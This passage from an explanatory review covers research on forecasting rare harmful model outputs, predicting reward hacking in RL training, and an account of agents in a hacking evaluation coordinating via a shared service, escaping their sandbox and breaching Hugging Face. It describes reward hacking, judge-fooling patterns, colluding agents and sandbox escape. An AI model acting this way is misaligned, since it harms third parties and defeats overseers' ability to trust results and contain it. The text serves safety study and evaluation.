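The other two types do not give a straight line. One has a heavier tail, so extreme scores are more common than the line implies, and the other has a fixed upper limit. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type partly by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls smoothly as computing power grows. The analogy is rather loose, and their measurements are better evidence.

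### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues compute a prompt's risk score from the probability $p$ that a language model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still produce that behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. The score is $-\log(-\log p)$, which is about −2.6 when $p$ is one in a million, −1.5 when it is 1% and 4.6 when it is 99%.

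They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens, then measured how likely several Claude models were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

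A second experiment was closer to agent behaviour. The researchers gave Claude thousands of system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or self-preserving. They forecast the highest probability of that answer under any of the system prompts, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

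A deployment can also go wrong without any especially bad prompt, because small chances of failure add up over many prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, using the measured probabilities for common prompts and the line for rarer ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, in this case of the chance that at least one unseen prompt will exceed a given level of harm. But there were only 2.3 unseen prompts for each tested one, which is far less extrapolation than going from 1,000 tests to a million uses, and all the prompts came from 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, but they too drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. They did not test attackers who adjust their prompts after seeing the model's replies.

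### Estimating the probability of one rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem with answers they could measure. They gave small language models random text of a particular type, such as fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would rate a given token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

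Importance sampling, which here searches for inputs that produce the token, gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton were more interested in a method that does not need to find such an input. It records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and joins every first part to every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method treats the two parts as independent but only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

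They pursue it because estimating the probability of an output can be easy even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, yet the probability of that output is clearly about 1 in $2^{256}$. The approach might also help with training, because changing a model to lower an estimate based on activations would not require anyone to find attacks first. Lowering an estimate that depends on a search is essentially adversarial training, which did not stop new attacks on KataGo.

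Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with the comparison. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an operator would not have. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a way to score the raw estimates, including zeros, and a new method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-100-million event could become eight steps that each succeed one time in ten.

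Their method usually performed best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An operator worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the less accurate estimate. All these experiments used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs, so they provide little evidence about an agent that acts over many steps.

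### Why the forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of Jones and colleagues' forecast into parts. Leaving out a remainder that is small for some types of tail,

$$\text{forecast} - \text{highest score in use} \approx T + C - G.$$

The term $T$ is noise from ranking the test scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but by luck it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 event. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. When the forecast comes from a line fitted through ten scores, the noise makes it too high on average. With 44 tests and 891 uses, for instance, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This bias may help explain why only about a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

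The term $C$ comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The term $G$ is the gap left by a rare kind of input that the tests lack, like the one that scored 12 in the worked example. It is never negative, so it can only push the forecast towards being too low. If such inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the total, the chance that $M$ tests miss them and $N$ uses include them is

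$$(1-\varepsilon)^M\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N\right],$$

or 99% in that example. A better curve would not help if the common inputs carry no information about how the agent handles the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, forecasting from 44 prompts at a time. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where the forecast was furthest below the true probability, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more or less predictable.

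The forecast can be too high as well as too low. With a similar offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when they used 1,000 test prompts, but too high when they used 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of reply length and of an automatic toxicity rating were too high at all three sizes, perhaps because those scores approach a ceiling that the line does not account for. An operator cannot add a fixed safety margin without knowing which of these cases applies.

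### Training an agent to suit the forecast

A better forecaster cannot recover information that the tests lack, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the agent instead. They took the idea from evaluation-aware RL, which they developed with Shripad Deshmukh in 2025. That method trains an agent to earn a high return and to behave so that a few short assessments accurately predict its return.

The new version targets the highest risk scores. At each training step, the researchers randomly split a large set of tasks into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They fit the line to the first set, measure its squared errors on the highest scores in the second, and adjust the network to reduce those errors. Because the split changes at every step, the network can't reduce the errors merely by raising the scores of particular fit tasks. The researchers also block any adjustment that would move an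 individual score toward higher risk.

The RL agent moves around an eight-by-eight grid and has ten steps to reach a goal. It gains 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for a trap and loses 0.01 for each step. Its risk score on each layout is its regret, the best possible return minus the return it can expect. The researchers calculate regret exactly by working backwards from the last step, as ACAS X's developers did with collisions.

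Most layouts have no traps, but about one in 650 is full of them. The agent can see the traps, so it could learn to avoid them. A fit set has 96 layouts and a deployment set has 1,920. In about four cases out of five, the deployment set contains trap layouts and the fit set doesn't, so the gap $G$ is built into the problem.

The password game does the same for a language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its instructions contain a secret password that it must never reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract it. The risk score depends on the probability that the reply begins with the password. Most prompts are moderately hard to resist, but 0.32% end in a string of tokens that a computer search optimised to make the model reveal the password. A fit set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains some.

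The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new layouts and passwords. Calibration means correcting the forecasts with a linear formula fitted to the training tasks.

| Training | Gridworld | Gridworld, calibrated | Password game | Password game, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 1 | Under 6 |
| To lower risk directly | 15 | 26 | Under 6 | Under 6 |
| To improve the forecast | 14 | 52 | About 60 | About 75 |

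In the password game, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before training and 1.8 after it. This training and direct training against leaks both lowered the highest leak probability by roughly 40 orders of magnitude, but that probability was much harder to forecast after direct training.

The gridworld result is less impressive. To lower risk directly there, the researchers used ordinary RL training to maximise the agent's return, and before calibration this improved the forecast as much as training for the forecast did. That makes sense, because an agent that learns to handle traps no longer has unusually high scores on trap layouts. Training for the forecast had an advantage only after calibration, apparently because the remaining errors were more regular. It also raised average return by 27%, compared with 18% for return maximisation, and reduced the worst regret by a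 factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6.

Some of these gains come from narrowing the range of scores, since a narrow range is easier to forecast whatever its shape. After Schwarzer and Niekum corrected for this in a harder version of the password game, the trained model's squared error was about five times the untrained model's. Lower leak probabilities are still useful, but the training had not straightened the tail. A gentler method that limits how far the scores can move or bunch up reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in that game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Most of that improvement remained after the correction, so it is better evidence that training can straighten a tail.

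### Would a new strategy show up in the scores?

A newly discovered strategy can easily be rare enough to make the forecast wrong. If an agent uses the strategy only in unusual situations, ordinary tests will probably miss them, and scores from other situations may contain no information about it. KataGo's weakness would have been hard to forecast for another reason. The program's estimate of its own chance of losing, which is an obvious risk score, usually stayed below 1% in the ring attacks until shortly before the capture. Games that came close to this failure without reaching it would probably have scored as safe.

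If the agent finds the strategy during further training, the old forecast no longer applies, and neither does an old count of clean tests. Operators can still use Jones and colleagues' approach to spot some new behaviour early. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, an operator can see the probability of a bad action rising before the agent ever takes it, but someone has to specify that action first. The offensive-word score, for example, would have missed dangerous advice given politely.

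A broader score such as regret avoids the need to name each failure, because any strategy that earns a poor return raises the agent's regret, even if nobody had imagined that strategy. A forecast based on regret can therefore warn of new kinds of blunder, but it misses reward hacking, where a strategy lowers regret by earning a high return in an unwanted way. For example, the boat that circled in CoastRunners would have received an excellent risk score if its operators had measured regret in game points.

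Operators cannot rule out that their tests are missing a kind of input just by checking that the tests resemble real use. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be arbitrarily close by two standard measures and still differ by any chosen amount at the one-in-$n$ level, if $n$ is large enough. An extra kind of input that appears in only two of every $n$ uses barely changes the overall distribution but can determine the worst case.

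### How training for predictability could hide risk

An agent that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a more accurate forecast does not imply a safer agent. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without blocking the adjustments that raised risk, and with a fixed split of the prompts, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The added risk was measurable, but an operator who looked only at forecast accuracy would have chosen the worse model.

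A model can also become more predictable because it has stopped being useful. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the forecast error fell in all 12 runs, and the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by at least 47 orders of magnitude on average at every model size. But the models the researchers then sampled gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary requests and mostly printed asterisks. The penalty meant to keep the models close to their original behaviour applied to a token that opens the model's private reasoning, while the damage was in the first token of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. In the gridworld, when they estimated each risk score from a single sampled episode, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 6.5, but the agent's average return fell from about 0.76 to 0.16. With 16 episodes for each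 score, both improved.

The password score covers only the first token, so a model could conceal a leak, and lower its score, by revealing the password later in the reply. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it first appeared after the first token. The trained model leaked it in none. The forecasts also improved under five forecasting methods that training had not used, which makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to one method.

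These checks are reassuring only about the kinds of attack that were in the training data. Training might lower the scores on all the familiar inputs without changing those on unfamiliar ones. The gap $G$ would then grow, and the operator would have more confidence in a forecast that had become worse. Schwarzer and Niekum describe this effect for training on harmless prompts alone, but their own method does not clearly prevent it when the training set lacks a rare kind of input.

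They tested new passwords and new layouts, but only of the kinds they had trained on. In one experiment, they drew the fit prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. Training still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but training had used the same division of families, so the model had already trained on the harsher attacks. A more informative experiment would leave one family of attacks out of training and include it in the deployment set. If the forecast for that family were less accurate than for the untrained model, the training would have hidden a risk.

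## Language models in training: predicting which loophole will be exploited, and when

Before paying to train a language model, operators want to know whether it will learn to cheat, which way of cheating will come first, and how soon. Several papers from 2026 try to predict this.

Developers now use RL to train language models on tasks that a computer can mark. The model answers a maths problem or writes a program, and a grader determines whether the result earns a reward. Some graders are ordinary programs that compare a number with the known answer or run tests on the code. Others are language models, usually called judges, which developers use where a fixed rule would be too rigid.

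In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a grader scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because training uses only these scores, it reinforces a wrong answer that the grader marks as correct just as it reinforces a right one.

### Why graders have loopholes

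Graders have bugs, like any other software. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists typical mistakes, all easy to make.

| Task | The grader's mistake | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Takes the first number in the text as the answer | Mentioning the right number, then concluding something else |
| Maths | Tolerates too large an error | A wrong number close to the right one |
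| Filling in a request to another program | Checks that the fields exist but not what they contain | The right form with the wrong values |
| Coding | Runs only the visible tests | Code written to pass those tests and no others |
| Coding | Accepts printed text as proof | A program that prints the expected result without computing it |

Ray wrote graders with these bugs and a stricter version of each, then generated answers designed to expose the difference. The buggy maths grader accepted 83% of the wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none, but this result covers only the wrong answers Ray thought to generate. A simple search using only the reward as feedback fooled the buggy maths grader within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a fixed set of answer templates, which made the task much easier than it would be for a model starting from nothing.

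*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models took shortcuts in longer tasks, such as searching through logs, when an honest solution was available. In one task, a model had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the checking script, which never loaded the classifier, and submitted an empty file and made-up scores.

The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by RL directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but then learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so this suggests but doesn't prove that RL was responsible. Stricter checks and less access to the grader's files cut the average rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still completed almost as many tasks.

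Two Claude models took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and the upper confidence limit on their rate was 1.3%. On harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Either increase alone could be due to chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. The absence of shortcuts on easier tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will take none on harder ones. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. They may also have been underestimates at the time, because Thaman's detection rules might miss new kinds of shortcut.

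### Which loophole comes first

A list of a grader's bugs does not show which ones a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accept absurd answers as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier work.

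A pattern can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Let $p$ be the model's propensity, meaning the share of its answers that follow the pattern before RL begins, and let $f$ be the share of the time that the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. If the model writes $N$ answers in each training step, the pattern earns on average

$$E = N\,p\,f$$

rewards per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues call this number the pattern's exposure.

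Each step used 32 problems with eight answers to each, so $N$ was 256. In one run, 2.13% of the model's answers merely asserted that an advanced algorithm had found the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The exposure was

$$E = 256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.33.$$

In another pattern, the answer claimed that certain theorems would prove it correct. This fooled the judge 90% of the time but appeared in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. Exposure therefore correctly predicted that the appeal to an algorithm would spread first.

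The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points, which happened in 12 runs. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation, since on hard problems the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

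The researchers also tested predictions they had written down before training. In four further runs they blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them. In another six they used only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and either the acceptance rate or the propensity gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

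Exposure also gives a rough date. In the main runs, the first exploitation came at about step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}},$$

probably because a pattern needs to collect a few hundred rewards before it takes over. For an exposure of 3.33, the formula gives step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153, and the pattern took hold at step 60. All six runs with two patterns fell inside their ranges, but all six were earlier than the central prediction. An operator who planned to stop training shortly before the predicted step would have stopped too late.

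All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, training gives each accepted answer a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer has a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, a trick may well be the only answer that receives any reward, so training pushes the model strongly towards it.

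An important limit on these results is that the researchers planted the patterns. Of 174,760 answers from the original model, only 19 followed any of the 14 patterns, and in three runs without planting, no pattern took hold within 300 steps. The researchers therefore mixed the patterns into a short round of training on examples before the RL began, and in the main experiment planted answers made up about a quarter of those examples. Lyu and colleagues knew which patterns to measure because they had chosen them, and they acknowledge that larger models may find others.

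Exposure also did not predict what happened after the first pattern had spread. In six runs, another pattern took hold later, and in all six it had a higher acceptance rate than the first. In one of these runs, "{" had an exposure of 4.33 and took hold at step 40. "Thought process:" had an exposure of only 1.46, but it took hold ten steps later and eventually replaced "{". Once one pattern fills most of each group, the group's average score is roughly that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. To predict where a long training run will end up, it therefore helps to look at the patterns that fool the judge most reliably, even if they are rare at the start.

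### When cheating becomes the norm

The timing formula came from runs that shared most of their settings. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict how the timing changes with the training recipe, which includes the size of the model, the order of the problems, the number of answers to each problem and the learning rate (how far each update moves the model). If $H_t$ is the share of answers at step $t$ that hack the reward, they define the onset as

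$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

the first step at which at least half the answers cheat. Repeated runs of the same recipe can have very different onsets, so they predict a range of onsets for each recipe.

The data came from 325 runs that trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on coding problems. Each problem had one of two known loopholes. Either the model could supply its own tests, or it could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the question.

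SimHack does not simulate the network itself. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats two operations. It draws a batch of imaginary answers $B_t$ from these probabilities, as a real training step would draw real ones, and it updates the table of probabilities $S_t$ according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

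The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already has, $\beta$ adds new ones, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to records of real runs. (Their software applies the update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities valid.)

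The simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe had an average error of 23.5%. The simulator was more accurate because onsets vary so much that five runs are a small sample, and it could produce 100.

The average makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they were. For one recipe, both had an error of exactly zero, probably because cheating never reached half of the answers and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Leaving that recipe out raises the average errors to 12.9% and 26.9%. An operator worried about the worst case will also care more about unusually early onsets than about the median. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset. On this measure, the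 simulator was barely better than the five real runs, with a loss of 0.079 against 0.083.

The simulator is still useful for choosing between recipes. The researchers designed several orders for the problems, picked four that did well in simulation, and trained real models with them. The onset came 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Starting with the easy problems, a common practice, made the onset earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks, which fits Lyu and colleagues' findings on hard problems. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute once an operator wants to compare more than about three recipes.

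SimHack needs reference runs on the same problems and a detector that can label every answer as a hack or not. If only the larger model can find a loophole, the smaller model's runs will contain no examples of it, and the simulator will presumably predict that nothing goes wrong. The threshold for onset, half of all answers, is also late, because a model that cheats in 10% of its answers is already a problem for most purposes.

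### Self-play against a judge

Both of these methods start from known loopholes, but a model trained on its own judgements can create errors that no judge accepted before. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without access to the correct ones. Training then used pairs of answers to the same problem to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Like GRPO, this method rewards whatever the judge accepts, though the details differ.

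After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem first. When the model could reason at length, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points. In a control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy did not widen.

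Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the new errors. Zhou tested the answers on judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. All three newly accepted 255 wrong answers, including 117 that none of them had accepted before. Even when all three judges had to agree, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and these judges evidently made many of the same ones.

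Zhou also derives a limit on how misleading the pass rate can become. If the model's accuracy is $A$ and the judge accepts a share $f$ of its wrong answers, the pass rate $P$ is at most $A + (1-A)f$, which is what it would be if the judge accepted every correct answer. Therefore

$$P - A \le (1-A)\,f \le 1 - A.$$

With an accuracy of 21%, the gap cannot exceed 79 percentage points, and it reached about 74. This limit reflects only the fact that a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than there are wrong ones. It holds for every kind of wrong answer, including kinds nobody has thought of, as long as accuracy does not fall during training. An operator can therefore know before training that a model that is usually wrong has far more room to exploit a judge than one that is usually right.

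Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. This small change worked much better than adding more judges. The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou told it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. The change helps only if the judge can solve the problem, and on coding tasks it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

Chance also played a large part. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The pass rate rose sharply in three runs and did not rise in the other two. If the true chance of a clean run is 40%, an operator who tries the recipe twice has a 16% chance of seeing two clean runs.

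### Deriving a failure from the rules

In some forms of self-play, people can work out what might go wrong from the rules alone. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model to insert bugs into real software and then repair them. In the role of challenger it creates a bug, and in the role of solver it tries to fix it, typically eight times. If a share $s$ of the attempts succeed, the challenger's reward for a valid bug is

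$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The aim is to encourage bugs that are difficult but not impossible. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The expected reward is then

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,p - 1.8\,(1-p)^8,$$

where the last term is the cost of the risk that all eight attempts fail. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues, who read the value from a graph, put it at around 0.2.

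They then asked how a very capable challenger could hold the solver at that success rate permanently. A challenger that writes the tests can write one that passes at random with that probability, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result for the same code would not prevent this, because the test could base its verdict on a hash of the solver's code, which is effectively random. If the challenger cannot change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program itself and make the code too obscure for the solver to find it.

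A challenger with fewer options could stick to one narrow type of task whose difficulty is easy to adjust, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers. With any of these strategies, the challenger earns close to its maximum reward while the solver learns little or nothing useful. In Go, a program with enough capacity should keep improving with more self-play, but Wei and colleagues conclude that their game needs only a limited amount, along with a steady supply of real code to keep the challenges varied.

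This prediction is impressive because it required no examples of the failure, only the reward formula and a list of what the challenger could do. It gives the kind of failure but not the rate, and a real challenger might never discover these strategies. Wei and colleagues say that a challenger unaware of its own situation may not be able to devise them. The problem they did see was more mundane. When they asked for bugs without further guidance, the model produced trivial one-line changes.

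Another of their experiments suggests that the incentive is weak in practice. Rewarding the challenger for any valid bug, regardless of the solver's success rate, worked almost as well as the full formula, probably because eight attempts give a very noisy measure of difficulty. Dropping the success rate from the reward would therefore remove the incentive for these strategies with little loss in performance, but nothing in the reward would then discourage bugs that are far too easy.

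### A loophole nobody had listed

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tasks for language-model agents, describes a loophole that the researchers discovered only during RL. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like text into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. The researchers added a check on the style of the agent's output, and the problem went away in later runs.

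Exposure, as Lyu and colleagues measured it, could not have predicted this, because they needed a detector for each pattern. But an operator could use the same idea without a list of patterns by sampling answers from the starting model, marking them with both the training grader and a more trustworthy check, and reading every wrong answer that the grader accepted. This would reveal any loophole that the model already uses fairly often, even one that nobody had thought of.

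Such an audit could miss rare patterns. By the rule of three, a pattern absent from 4,000 sampled answers probably has a propensity below 0.075%, which puts its exposure at 256 answers a step below 0.19. That limit is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, which lasted 300 steps. Many training runs are longer, though, and at an exposure of 0.19 their timing formula would put the takeover at around step 1,500, although this extrapolates far beyond their data. The audit might also have missed the loophole in *Gaia2* because the agent's text became more complex as training went on, so the starting model may have produced nothing that would have fooled the judge.

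A trustworthy check is also useful during training. Zhou compared the judge's pass rate with the true accuracy, and a growing gap between them is a warning sign, whichever trick causes it. This detects a loophole only after the model has begun to exploit it, but it can do so before the trick dominates. The operator has to keep the check out of the reward, because otherwise training would favour answers that exploit the check as well. The check also requires tasks with known answers, and many tasks that developers give to judges have none.

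Deriving failures from the rules, as Wei and colleagues did, can reveal a loophole that nobody has seen, and it works best when the rules are short and precise. It would probably not have helped with *Gaia2*, because no written rule describes how a language model will react to a page of strange code.

The most promising way to find unlisted loopholes before training is to have other models search for them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to pass 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work, and gave them no access to the graders' code. The models found exploits in 409 of the tasks. The researchers then had a fairly weak model alternate between attacking and repairing the graders for 102 tasks. A stronger model's attempts to cheat succeeded 70% of the time before the repairs and 12% afterwards.

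When the stronger model could read the graders' code, it still cheated successfully in 63% of attempts after the repairs, down from 99%. The search removed many flaws that nobody had listed, but it gave no upper limit on how many remained. More capable models will probably find some of those. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

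## Cyber agents in 2026: escapes from tests, and what the law expects operators to foresee

A language model that fools a grader during training usually just spoils the training run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, trying to fool a grader, left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI uses it to measure how well a model can hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of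 which was supposed to work alone.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of them discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the service to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to defeat that check.

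Some agents thought that Hugging Face's systems might hold clues about the scorer. One agent found login credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, others found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and about 700 agents joined the intrusion. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were worried about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking for days after they had the right flag, although this did not raise their scores.

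Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and contacted the FBI. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

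### What the isolation assumed

OpenAI relied on containment, running each agent in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with controls on what it could reach. Containment holds as long as everything on the sandbox's boundary works as designed, and it suits a test in which the agent is supposed to attack things.

The package service was on that boundary. Agents could contact it to install software, and it could contact the internet. The bound therefore depended on the service having no flaw the agents could exploit, even though the test was measuring how well they exploit flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got through by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

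A sandbox becomes less secure as the agent inside it becomes more capable, so tests with an earlier model may be weak evidence that it will contain the next one. A shield on a robot also rests on assumptions, such as working brakes, but the brakes do not become less reliable as the robot gets better at its job.

Running more agents also makes an escape more likely. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a trial of 1,000 agents would end without an escape 90% of the time, but a run of 20,000 would have an 86% chance of at least one. These figures assume that the agents work separately. If they share a message board, all of them can use what one discovers, and several can each supply part of an attack that none could complete alone.

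These evaluations also lacked the monitors that OpenAI already used to read models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but the people who made it already knew what to look for.

### Two months of warnings

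OpenAI's technical report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address, so the company had foreseen this kind of failure. It apparently had not foreseen that agents on separate tasks would organise themselves, or that they would attack another company to learn about a scorer.

But much of this had already happened on a smaller scale. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. An alert the next day led responders to that run and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

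The agents' heavy use then crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and a new way out. Some people inside the company knew what the earlier messages meant, but that knowledge had not reached the leaders handling the July response, who could have acted on it.

OpenAI described the incident as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, disagrees in *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), pointing out that flawed tasks, persistent agents and shared infrastructure are all common. They were also connected here, which made the combination more likely. Agents that rarely give up will keep searching when a task is impossible, and a long search is likely to find whatever else the infrastructure allows. Of the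 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By 5 July at the latest, another escape through the package service was reasonably foreseeable, although the choice of Hugging Face as the target was not.

OpenAI has since tightened its isolation so that compromising a single service should not open a path to the internet. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures rely less on any one assumption and make it less important to predict the next escape route.

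### Why the agents had no reason to stop

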